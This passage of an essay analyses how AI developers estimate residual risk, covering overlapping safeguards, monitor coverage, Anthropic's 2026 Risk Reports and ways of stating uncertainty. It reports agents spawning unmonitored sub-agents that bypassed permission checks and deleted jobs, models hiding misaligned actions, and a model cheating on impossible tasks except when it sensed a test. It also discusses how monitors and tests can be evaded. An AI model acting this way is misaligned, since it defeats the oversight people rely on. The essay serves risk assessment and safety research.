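This is three times the original estimate. The expected loss rises from $50,000 a year to about $150,000, so the agent no longer meets a limit of $100,000.

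Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It limits how far the risk can fall, because improving either control doesn't reduce the 1% of cases in which neither works. The table shows what happens to 10,000 harmful attempts when each control misses 10%.

| Number of controls | Successful attempts if controls are independent | Successful attempts if one fault disables all controls in 1% of cases |
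|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| 2 | 100 | 199 |
| 3 | 10 | 110 |
| 4 | 1 | 101 |

With the shared fault, adding a fourth control cuts the estimated risk by 90% but the actual risk by only about 8%, so the developer would do better to find the fault.

The rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an incident at Anthropic much like the database example. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped permission checks, and Anthropic's automated monitoring did not cover them either. Anthropic discovered the problem when one of these agents deleted a large number of jobs. The company believes the agent made a mistake while deleting its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm it. Multiplying the usual failure rates of permission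 checks and monitoring would have given a small chance of both failing, but neither control applied to these agents.

Two controls can also fail together when neither is faulty, because the same cases are difficult for both. In the earlier example of a public service, refusals stop 90% of 2,000 attempts and a filter stops 95% of the rest, so 10 succeed. But if the developer trained the model and the filter on similar examples of harmful requests, an unusual request may get past both. The filter might stop 95% of all attempts but only 80% of those the model fails to refuse, in which case 40 succeed.

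A more accurate formula for two controls is

share that gets through = share that control 1 misses × share of those that control 2 also misses

This version does not assume independence, but it is harder to use because somebody has to measure the second control on the cases the first one missed. The database company could do this by planting imitation destructive commands in a copy of its database. It would need about 100 commands to see reviewers make ten mistakes. If both controls fail together in 0.5% of cases, it would need about 2,000 to see ten joint failures. Multiplying two separate test results takes much less testing.

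The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers test controls both separately and together. Separate tests locate weaknesses earlier and more precisely. Combined tests better reflect real use and can expose problems between components that work properly on their own.

A company can also reduce the overlap by choosing controls that work differently. Backups can restore data even when the command that deleted it looked harmless, so they complement the reviewers better than a second review team would.

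### Traffic that a control does not reach

Coverage is the share of a system's use in which a control is actually running. If harmful requests are spread evenly across that use, then

share that gets through = (1 − coverage) + coverage × failure rate

If a filter stops 99% of the harmful requests that reach it, but 2% of harmful requests never reach it, the share that gets through is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 3%. Improving the filter so that it stops 99.9% would lower this only to 2.1%. Keeping the filter at 99% and raising coverage from 98% to 99% would lower it slightly more, to 2.0%.

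Harmful requests may not be spread evenly, though. If the uncovered 2% of traffic contains 20% of the harmful requests, about 21% of all harmful requests get through. If the uncovered traffic comes from a few trusted employees, the gap may add almost no risk. An assessor therefore has to know who uses the uncovered routes as well as how much traffic they carry.

Some controls have low coverage by design. Anthropic uses AI monitors to check its staff's use of its models after the fact. According to rud.is, one monitor samples 25% of potentially impactful actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic that involves software tools.

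Suppose a monitor examines 0.2% of a model's actions and recognises 90% of the harmful ones it examines. It has a 0.18% chance of catching any one harmful action. If the model repeats the action 1,000 times, the chance of catching it at least once is about 83%. The monitor can therefore detect repeated behaviour, but it offers almost no protection against a single irreversible action.

### Eleven months without the biological filters

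Anthropic disclosed a much larger gap in its second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026. The company uses filters, which it calls blocking classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers.

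About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these users, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of the vendors could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

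The cause was a software flag, intended only for internal use, that switched off the blocking and stopped the system from recording the filters' alarms. Anthropic, quoted by The Next Web, explains that flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The logs therefore looked as if nobody had asked for anything dangerous, and nobody could tell from them that the blocking was off.

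The lack of alarms could have been a clue that the filters weren't working. Some users of these platforms were red-teamers, who send dangerous requests on purpose to test a model, so working filters should have raised many alarms. Anyone who compared alarms per million exchanges across platforms might have noticed that these platforms had none.

Anthropic still had the conversations and could search them later. It used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message that people had sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have had either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

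This is reassuring, but reading flagged transcripts mainly shows how many alarms were false, not how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. The red-teaming exercises could help estimate the misses, because Anthropic could count what share of the deliberately dangerous conversations the model flagged.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to rud.is, Anthropic reasons that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. Mowshowitz agrees that sustained use is probably more dangerous, but thinks even one exchange could matter to someone with only a few obstacles left.

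The gap also changed a rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 rated the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The safeguards it listed included the filters, which Anthropic had assessed through bug bounties and other red-teaming, and manual vetting of users exempt from them. But at the time, tens of thousands of contractors were in effect exempt, and Anthropic had left their vetting to the vendors.

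In August, Anthropic conceded that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It raised the rating to "low but not negligible", according to Mowshowitz and Clubic's French news report *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026). The Next Web simplifies this to a rise from "very low" to "low", and reports that Anthropic also applied the higher rating retroactively to February. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the separate rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low" because of cybersecurity incidents.

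The February rating gave the filters credit for traffic they did not reach. Better filter tests would not have corrected this error, because they measure how well a filter works where it is running. The risk in February was already higher than Anthropic thought, and finding the gap only corrected the estimate.

How much higher depends on what share of harmful attempts came through the feedback platforms, which is hard to estimate. Suppose the filters stop 99% of attempts wherever they run. If 1 in 1,000 attempts came through the platforms, the share that wasn't stopped would rise from 1% to 1.1%, which hardly matters. If 1 in 10 did, it would rise to 10.9%. We can't work out the platforms' share of harmful attempts from the 133 million exchanges, since nearly all of them were presumably harmless.

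Anthropic also concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which is a reason for caution even after the company closed this gap. Mowshowitz describes two more failures that nobody noticed for some time. Filters that should have kept certain transcripts out of Anthropic's training data failed to do so for several generations of models. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, which Anthropic discovered only in a later review.

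Coverage therefore needs its own test. A developer can list every route people use to reach a model, then regularly send a harmless test request along each one to check that the filter blocks it and records an alarm. The database company could do the same by issuing a dummy deletion from every account the agent can use. These checks take far less effort than red-teaming, but they only cover routes on the list. Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms a source of risk, so it might have left them off its list.

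### Controls that weaken

A control that covers everything can still become less effective after testing. Reviewers who have approved harmless commands for months may start to read commands less carefully. If they stop 90% of destructive commands in the first half of the year and 70% in the second, they miss 20% on average, so the residual risk is double what a January test would suggest.

Filters can weaken because attackers learn to evade them, and the Frontier Model Forum expects some safeguards to become less effective as the technology develops. A change to the model can also weaken a control, even if the control itself stays the same. For example, Anthropic's monitors rely partly on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write reasoning that reveals less about its behaviour.

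Anthropic found that it had accidentally let models' reasoning influence the rewards in some of its training. Mowshowitz quotes its estimates of the share of training episodes affected: 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Anthropic believes the error made it substantially harder to monitor Mythos Preview by reading its reasoning. A detection rate measured on Opus 4.6 would therefore be too optimistic for Mythos Preview, even with the same monitor.

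A claim that a control "stops 95%" is incomplete without the test date and model version. The developer should retest the control whenever it changes the model, the control or the group of people with access.

### Evidence that a control works

Red-teaming is the most direct way to measure a control, but the result depends on who does it. Mowshowitz observes that UK AISI seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. Without UK AISI's tests, the same filters would have looked stronger. Anthropic wants its internal red team to become better at finding potential jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined.

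A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses. It attracts people with more varied skills than a company could hire, and it can continue for as long as the control is in use. But to calculate the control's failure rate, the company would also need to know how many attempts the control stopped, and participants have little reason to report those. Even a bounty that finds nothing doesn't show that the failure rate is zero.

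Live monitoring provides evidence from real users and can show a control getting worse over time, but it counts only the failures that the monitor recognises. Anthropic's internal monitoring has a second stage that removes false alarms, leaving researchers only about 50 cases a week to read. According to Mowshowitz, this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the real alarms. If the first stage catches 90% of harmful actions and the second keeps 40% of those, researchers see only 36%. A small number of confirmed incidents could mean that the models behave well or that the second stage discards too many real alarms.

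Sometimes a developer can measure the harm itself. Anthropic, for example, tries to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on its models' outputs. One defence replaces some of the text a model produces between actions with a shorter paraphrase. To test its defences, Anthropic trained models on transcripts of its own models' work and measured how much they improved. According to rud.is, the defences clearly reduced the improvement in coding and cybersecurity, but results in biology were mixed. A control can therefore deserve much more credit against one harm than against another. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get round them.

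Other evidence is more indirect. Anthropic has considered whether someone could use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, to hijack the agent for work on biological weapons. It argues that anyone who could hijack agents reliably would already be doing so for profit, to get free use of the models. No large operation of this kind is known, which suggests that reliable hijacking is difficult. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that someone would have noticed such an operation.

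An outside audit can test the reasoning as well as the controls. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, with access to some unpublished material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating of "very low". The review did not cover the biological filters. An auditor who checked only the written argument about those filters could easily have missed that they were off, and would have needed access to the systems to find out.

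Anthropic gave a METR employee three weeks to attack its internal monitoring. The employee found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed, but none were as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. This result is stronger evidence that Anthropic understands its monitoring's weaknesses than that the monitoring is effective.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but had not done so for the August report. Anthropic had Claude review the misalignment section, with access to internal messages, documents and code. Claude judged the section largely faithful, but called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". Few outside auditors get that much access, but Claude was reviewing its own developer's assessment of the risks Claude itself poses.

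### Recording and accepting what remains

A safety case can bring this evidence together. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to adapt safety cases for safeguards and to turn test results into estimates of residual risk. Those estimates cover individual controls, how they work together, and the security of the surrounding systems.

For the database agent, the case might rest on five claims:

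| Claim | Evidence | What would call it into question |
|---|---|---|
| The agent issues about 10 destructive commands a year | A year of logs | A new model or new tasks |
| Every deletion goes through the approval step | Dummy deletions from every account | A new account or tool |
| Reviewers stop 90% of destructive commands | Planted commands | Fewer reviewers or more work |
| Backups restore 95% of what reviewers miss | Trial restorations | A change to the database |
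| No single fault disables both controls | A check of accounts and permissions | A setting that both controls share |

If all five claims hold, the remaining risk is $50,000 a year. If the last one is wrong and a fault disables both controls in 1% of cases, the risk rises to about $150,000. With a limit of $100,000, the decision depends on the last claim, which is also the hardest to test.

The claims in a safety case can fail together, just as controls can, and claims that depend on one another provide less support than the same number of independent ones. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes eight numbered claims, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too.

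The same section breaks each risk into the probability that misalignment occurs, the harm to expect if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. This is the residual-risk formula with severity included. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as a definition but doubts anyone can measure its terms. Writing them out still helps because a critic can say which term looks wrong.

A safety case should also name the person who accepts the remaining risk. Anthropic discovered the gap in its biological filters only after publishing the February report, so whoever approved that report accepted a smaller risk than the company was running.

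Recording the claims alongside the acceptance makes it clear when someone has to reconsider. If the database company finds an account that skips approval and can delete backups, the estimated risk rises from $50,000 a year to $150,000, and the manager who accepted the lower figure has to decide again whether the agent should keep running.

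## Stating how uncertain a rating is

A manager who accepts a risk of $50,000 a year needs to know how reliable that estimate is, because it could come from ten years of logs or from one engineer's guess. Most AI risks are rated in words, which give even less information about the underlying estimate.

A developer who calls a risk "low" may mean that the harm is improbable, that good evidence shows it to be improbable, or only that nobody has found evidence of a high risk. Suppose the database company has never lost data and has never tried to restore a backup. It has no evidence of a high risk, but it won't have good evidence of a low one until somebody tries a restoration. The backups may still work, in which case the probability of a loss is low but the company doesn't know it.

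Reviewers can therefore accept a rating while rejecting the argument for it. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers who found too little support for Anthropic's February rating on automated research still agree that the risk was very low. They object to the rigour of the overall argument and to how Anthropic interpreted some of its results.

The weakest meaning of "low" can mislead even a careful developer. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models and acknowledged that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise deliberately misconfigured to have no permitted solution. Anthropic still finds it hard to identify the most worrying behaviour before release.

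A clean audit is less reassuring the more often the audit would miss a real problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a severe flaw, and an audit finds nothing. The chance falls to about 0.6% if the audit catches 95% of such flaws, but only to about 5% if it catches half. The developer can write "we found no evidence of a severe flaw" in both cases, although the remaining risk differs by a factor of almost ten.

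### Likelihood and confidence in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, needs its hundreds of authors to state uncertain findings in the same way. Its 2010 guidance note, by Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues, gives them two separate scales, one for how probable an outcome is and one for how well founded the finding is.

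The likelihood scale ties each term to a range of probabilities:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by considering the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and how far it agrees. Under the guidance, they should not treat confidence as a probability. For example, someone who has tossed a fair coin a thousand times can say with very high confidence that heads is "about as likely as not". Another thousand tosses would increase that confidence, but the probability would stay at 50%.

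Authors usually give a likelihood only when their confidence is high or very high. Under the guidance, they should present low-confidence findings only for areas of major concern, and should explain why they are presenting them. Most catastrophic risks from AI would be major concerns with little evidence, so an AI developer who followed this practice would often have to explain why it was presenting a low-confidence finding.

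The bottom of the likelihood scale is too coarse for such risks, because "exceptionally unlikely" covers both a 1 in 200 and a 1 in a million chance of a catastrophe. A developer could keep the two-part structure and replace the lowest term with order-of-magnitude bands like those in PRA for AI.

Defining the terms doesn't ensure that readers use the definitions. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. The answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so people read "very likely" as less probable than the official range and "very unlikely" as more probable. The answers also varied widely, partly according to the volunteers' views on climate change.

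When the researchers printed the numerical range next to the term, people gave more consistent answers that were closer to the official meaning, and distinguished better between neighbouring terms. Budescu and colleagues later repeated the work with more than 10,000 people, in 25 samples covering 24 countries and 17 languages, and found the same pattern.

Experts also disagree about what such words mean. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to write that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the work, later asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

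Vague words don't always favour the developer, because readers who take "very unlikely" to mean something closer to 50% than intended will overestimate the danger. But the experiments give reason to doubt that most readers see much difference between "low" and "very low". Those words leave even more room for disagreement than "unlikely" does, because a risk rating includes severity as well as likelihood.

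### How uncertainty raises the expected risk

Someone who cares only about average losses might think that confidence is a side issue. The database agent shows why it isn't. Suppose the company is 95% sure that the approval step and the backups work as described, which would mean a loss of $50,000 a year. It sees a 5% chance that neither works at all, which would mean a loss of $10 million. The expected loss is

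0.95 × $50,000 + 0.05 × $10 million = $547,500 a year

The company's best guess is still $50,000, but a small doubt about the controls makes the expected loss eleven times as high, because the bad case is much worse than the good one.

The same thing happens when an assessor gives a range for a probability. Suppose the assessor's best guess for the annual probability of some catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. This is a median, because the assessor thinks the true value is as likely to be above it as below it. The assessor is also 90% sure that the true value lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve, is a common way to represent this judgement. Under that distribution, the best guess is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

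The mean of a lognormal distribution is

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ measures the spread of the natural logarithm. In a bell curve, 90% of the values lie within 1.645σ of the middle. Here the range extends by a factor of 100 in each direction, so σ = ln(100) / 1.645 ≈ 2.8. The multiplier is e^3.92, or about 50, and the mean is therefore about 1 in 200.

The mean is the figure to use for the chance that the catastrophe happens this year. If an assessor made many estimates like this one, and the ranges were sound, about 1 in 200 of the catastrophes would happen in a given year, rather than the 1 in 10,000 given by the median.

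The width of the range has a very large effect, as the next table shows for three ranges with the same median.

| Median | 90% range | Mean | Mean compared with median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 8,000 | 1.25 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,750 | 2.7 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 50 times |

In the widest case, more than four-fifths of the mean comes from the 5% of the distribution above 1 in 100. An assessor who wants to defend a low rating should therefore focus mostly on the worst plausible cases, since refining the best guess will barely help.

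The mean is sensitive to the shape of the distribution at the extremes, where there is least evidence. A lognormal curve gives a little weight to values above 1, which are impossible for a probability. Capping these at 1 changes the mean to about 1 in 250. If the assessor could rule out values above 1 in 100 and treated them as exactly 1 in 100, the mean would be about 1 in 900, with the same median and 90% range. All these figures are well above 1 in 10,000, but assessors who report the mean should state their assumptions about the extremes.

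More research can lower or raise the mean. A good test result lowers it by making the worst cases less plausible, and a bad result raises it. If raters knew in advance which result they would get, the mean would already reflect it.

### What a run of clean tests can show

Developers often support a low rating with tests in which nothing went wrong. The rule of three is a quick way to estimate how high the failure rate could still be. After n independent tests with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. An upper confidence bound is a value that the true rate is unlikely to exceed, given the observations. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

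Suppose the database company plants 300 destructive commands and its reviewers stop every one. The bound on their miss rate is 3/300, or 1%. Reviewers who miss 1% of such commands would have only about a 5% chance of stopping all 300, because 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05, and reviewers who miss more would have a smaller chance. But reviewers who miss 0.5% would stop all 300 about 22% of the time, so the test gives the company little reason to believe that the miss rate is zero.

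The 3 comes from finding the failure rate p at which a clean run has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

To lower the bound to 1 in a million, the company would need about 3 million tests with no failures. At one test a minute, that would take nearly six years. A single failure would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

Software can send test requests to a model much faster than one a minute, so a developer could easily run 3 million. It is harder to meet the rule's assumptions, which are that the tests are independent, resemble real use, and reveal any failure that occurs. Three hundred rewordings of one dangerous request are closer to one test than to 300, because a filter that detects the first will probably detect the rest.

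The assumption that tests resemble real use fails when someone is attacking the system. A filter that misses 1 in 1,000 requests drawn at random will stop nearly all careless misuse. But an attacker looks for a request that works and then keeps using it, so the filter's failure rate against that person can approach 100%. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes this point about security in general, saying that a defence that covers 99% of the possible lines of attack may succeed only 1% of the time. It is part of a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI.

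Recent models can also break the assumption, because they often suspect they are being tested. Mowshowitz describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, then gave it coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. When the researchers presented the exercise as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less and often reasoned that it was expected not to cheat. The same framing had no significant effect on the model before that training.

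If a model can recognise tests, most of its clean results may not count. Suppose it passes 300 tests but recognises 270 of them, and behaves well in those whatever it would do elsewhere. Only the other 30 are informative, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to about 10%. If it recognises all 300, the developer has learned nothing about its behaviour in real use.

Anthropic argues that such awareness only partly undermines its assessments of whether models are misaligned. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them quite a bit, and much more if a model is dangerously misaligned, which is the case the tests are meant to detect. More tests of the same kind would not easily answer his objection, because a model that hid its behaviour in the first thousand would presumably hide it in the next.

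### The four ratings of February 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covered four threats. The table shows how Anthropic rated the risk from each after taking its safeguards into account.

| Threat | Overall rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models in high-stakes settings | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Automated research and development | "Very low" |
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
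| Novel chemical or biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

Only the rating for novel weapons includes a separate statement about uncertainty, as the IPCC's scheme would require. The threat is that a team with moderate resources, perhaps with expert support, makes a new kind of weapon able to do far more damage than COVID-19 did. Anthropic called this threat model inherently uncertain. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not help well-resourced teams make such weapons and could not help novices enough either. The only current safeguard its summary listed for this threat was continued monitoring of the model's capabilities. The rating therefore depended on the model lacking the ability, so any error in judging that ability would also have been an error in the rating.

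Readers can't tell whether Anthropic had already accounted for the uncertainty when it chose "low". If "low" described its best guess, the substantial uncertainty would be a reason to think the expected risk was higher. If Anthropic had chosen "low" instead of "very low" because it was unsure, raising the estimate again would count the uncertainty twice.

The other ratings are unclear in smaller ways. Two of the "very low" ratings include "not negligible", but the one for automated research does not, which may or may not mean that Anthropic considered that risk negligible. Below the table, Anthropic wrote that risks were "low for each of our priority threat models", although it had rated three of them "very low". It therefore used "low" both for one particular level and for all the levels in use.

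The February summary gives no probabilities alongside its ratings, which would have settled these questions. Anthropic did quantify a related phrase when it said it was prioritising forms of sabotage that could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. A footnote gives a proportional increase of 50% or more as an example.

This number measures how bad successful sabotage would be, not how likely it is. It is a relative increase, so the absolute harm depends on the chance of catastrophe without it. A 50% increase would add 1 in 2,000 to a baseline of 1 in 1,000, and 1 in 20 to a baseline of 1 in 10. People who work on AI disagree about that baseline by far more than a factor of 100.

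The August report contains more numbers, but most of them measure what the models can do. For example, Anthropic tested whether models could find the causes of technical problems that its staff had already solved. According to Mowshowitz, its unreleased Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of them, and Anthropic thinks about 85% would indicate a model that could fully substitute for its research staff. Anthropic wrote that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood for the danger from automated research. Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" risk, so he considers the final choice among them a matter of feel.

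### The August change for misalignment

For about ten months, Anthropic rated the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions as "very low", and then it changed the rating.

| Date | Main models assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
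| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

The first rating comes from a pilot report in which Anthropic looked back at the risk as it stood that summer. Reviewers agreed with the rating but had doubts about some of the evidence, much as METR later did for automated research.

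By April, Anthropic had seen earlier versions of Mythos Preview take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks and, in rare cases, hide what they were doing. It did not think this implied a significantly higher risk of seriously harmful actions. Anthropic told readers that the risk had risen but kept its rating at "very low". Without numbers, nobody outside the company could tell whether the increase covered most of the "very low" range or hardly any of it.

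Anthropic (2026) first rated alignment risk as "low" in the executive summary of the system card (the document it publishes about a new model) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but as "very low" in the body. It corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June, then raised the rating to "low" less than two months later.

By August, Anthropic was attributing the increase in its risk rating to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", as quoted by The Next Web. But it added that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Mowshowitz similarly writes that Anthropic's claims led to a rating of "very low" for the main risks it analysed, but that it chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had increased.

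Anthropic said it chose a different word because of uncertainty, which it attributed to the incidents. An unexpected incident is evidence that the assessors may misunderstand the models, so The Next Web draws too sharp a contrast when it describes the change as a response to uncertainty and not to new evidence. Such an incident can leave the assessors' best guess unchanged and still make the bad cases more plausible, which raises the expected risk. Anthropic's two statements are consistent if "very low" was its best guess and "low" was its rating after allowing for the chance that it was wrong, though it did not say it used the words this way.

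Mowshowitz agrees that the uncertainty justified at least "low", and is inclined to say "medium" himself. He also argues that the overall risk can't be lower than the risk from any one source. Anthropic separately rated the risk from misalignment that someone causes on purpose, for example by tampering with training data, as low, so the overall risk had to be at least low whatever Anthropic concluded about accidental misalignment. On this reading, the arguments could not have supported "very low" even before the incidents.

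The word "low" also does not show that the rating was disputed. According to The Next Web, Claude disclosed in its review of the misalignment section that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Under the IPCC's scheme, such disagreement can lower the stated confidence, so readers would learn of it from the rating itself.

Anthropic was more open about its confidence on another subject. In a passage on Model 2 quoted by Axios, it wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports" and explained that its most concrete tests no longer register increases in what models can do. This is a confidence statement in the IPCC's sense because it describes a loss of evidence and gives the cause.

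The February and August ratings also cover somewhat different events. In February, Anthropic included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of sabotage. According to Mowshowitz, the August threat model excludes honest mistakes and careless code. Anthropic thus raised the rating while narrowing what it covered, so the risks common to both reports may have increased more than the two ratings suggest. Mowshowitz thinks the exclusion is a mistake, because an AI system can do great damage while pursuing some other aim, without intending harm.

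### Unreasonable confidence and false precision

Collman and colleagues accuse AI developers of expressing more confidence than their knowledge justifies. They give their own views, not those of MIRI as a whole. They examined frameworks that five companies published between December 2023 and March 2025, before Anthropic began publishing its Risk Reports.

Part of Collman and colleagues' evidence is how companies word their claims. They would add "we believe" to Anthropic's statement that its second-lowest level of safeguards was "appropriate for all of our current models". In Google DeepMind's description of safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm", they would replace "pose" with "we assess to pose". Without these words, a company treats its test results as the facts about the model and leaves out the possibility that a dangerous model could pass the tests.

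Collman and colleagues found the same problem in how companies handled poorly understood risks. Anthropic left extremely persuasive AI out of its commitments because the ability was not yet well enough understood. They reply that a poorly understood risk may still be a large one. A well-supported claim that the chance of catastrophe from persuasion was below a stated figure would have been a good reason to leave it out.

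The oil industry, in their account, does this better. Companies there assume that they have missed something. They distinguish risks they have formally documented from risks they had not expected, and they investigate accidents and near misses partly to move risks from the second group to the first.

Collman and colleagues ask companies for numbers, including guesses, for the total risk, how reliable each safeguard is, how often tests miss a danger, and how much residual risk the company would accept. Companies should also explain each figure. Even "a 5% chance of catastrophe through pathways we have not anticipated" would meet the request. They argue that an order-of-magnitude guess is useful because a 20% chance of disaster calls for very different decisions from a 0.2% chance.

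They also think the numbers are missing because an honest estimate would show that continuing to build more capable models is reckless, which gives companies a strong incentive not to make one. The incentive is real, but the missing numbers don't prove that companies acted on it. A company that didn't know how to estimate the risk would leave them out too, and Stelling and colleagues found that risk analysis was weak even when they combined the best practices of twelve companies.

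Anthropic's Risk Reports do part of what Collman and colleagues asked for. They give an overall rating after safeguards, discuss what might be wrong with it, and have acknowledged errors such as the gap in the biological filters. However, they still use words instead of the requested probabilities.

The usual argument for rating risk in words is that a made-up number is worse. A reader who sees "0.03%" will assume that somebody measured it, and will remember the figure after forgetting the caveats. A company can also pick a number that suits it, and a wrong number looks more scientific than a wrong adjective. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend broad bands for unprecedented events partly for this reason.

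Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, attribute much of the uncertainty about advanced AI to incomplete knowledge. There is little historical data, outsiders lack access to the models, and developers produce models through an optimisation process that gives them no blueprint of how the models work. They expect this uncertainty to last as long as developers build AI the way they do now.

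Touzet and colleagues nevertheless favour more quantitative work, though they accept that it is not always feasible. Like Wisakanto and colleagues, they want developers to estimate a risk step by step. Where data is missing, they would question experts using structured methods, check how well the experts' probabilities match events, and report the uncertainty explicitly. Reporting the uncertainty answers much of the objection about false precision, because a range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 could hardly seem precise.

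NASA, which Collman and colleagues hold up as an example, has provided evidence for both sides. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA staff for the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight. Working engineers said about 1 in 100, and managers said about 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure was falsely precise and had helped make the shuttle look safe. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

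Yet because the managers had given a number, Feynman could show that they were wrong. He pointed out that 1 in 100,000 would mean launching a shuttle every day for 300 years and expecting to lose only one. If they had said "very low", he could not have done this calculation, and the engineers might have used the same words.

A range keeps that advantage and is harder to mistake for a measurement. To use invented figures, suppose Anthropic had put the annual risk from misalignment between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 in February, and between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 in August. Readers would have seen that its best guess was still 1 in 10,000 but that it had become much less sure. Assuming lognormal distributions, they could have calculated that the expected risk had risen about nineteenfold. They could then have debated whether the company should act on the best guess, the mean or the upper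 end of the range.

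## Conservative defaults when evidence is missing

An assessor who can only place a risk between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 still has to decide what to do about it. One option is to use a conservative default, a cautious assumption that holds until evidence shows otherwise. For example, the database company might assume that its backups don't work if nobody has yet restored data from them.

A complete default has three parts: the presumption, the evidence that would overturn it, and the person who decides whether that evidence is good enough. For the backups, the evidence might be at least 95 successes in 100 trial restorations, and the head of security might be the judge. If the company doesn't specify the evidence it wants, the presumption could last forever or be dropped after one lucky restoration. If it doesn't name a judge, the team that runs the agent could declare the backups sound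 to avoid the work of testing them.

### Origins in chemical regulation

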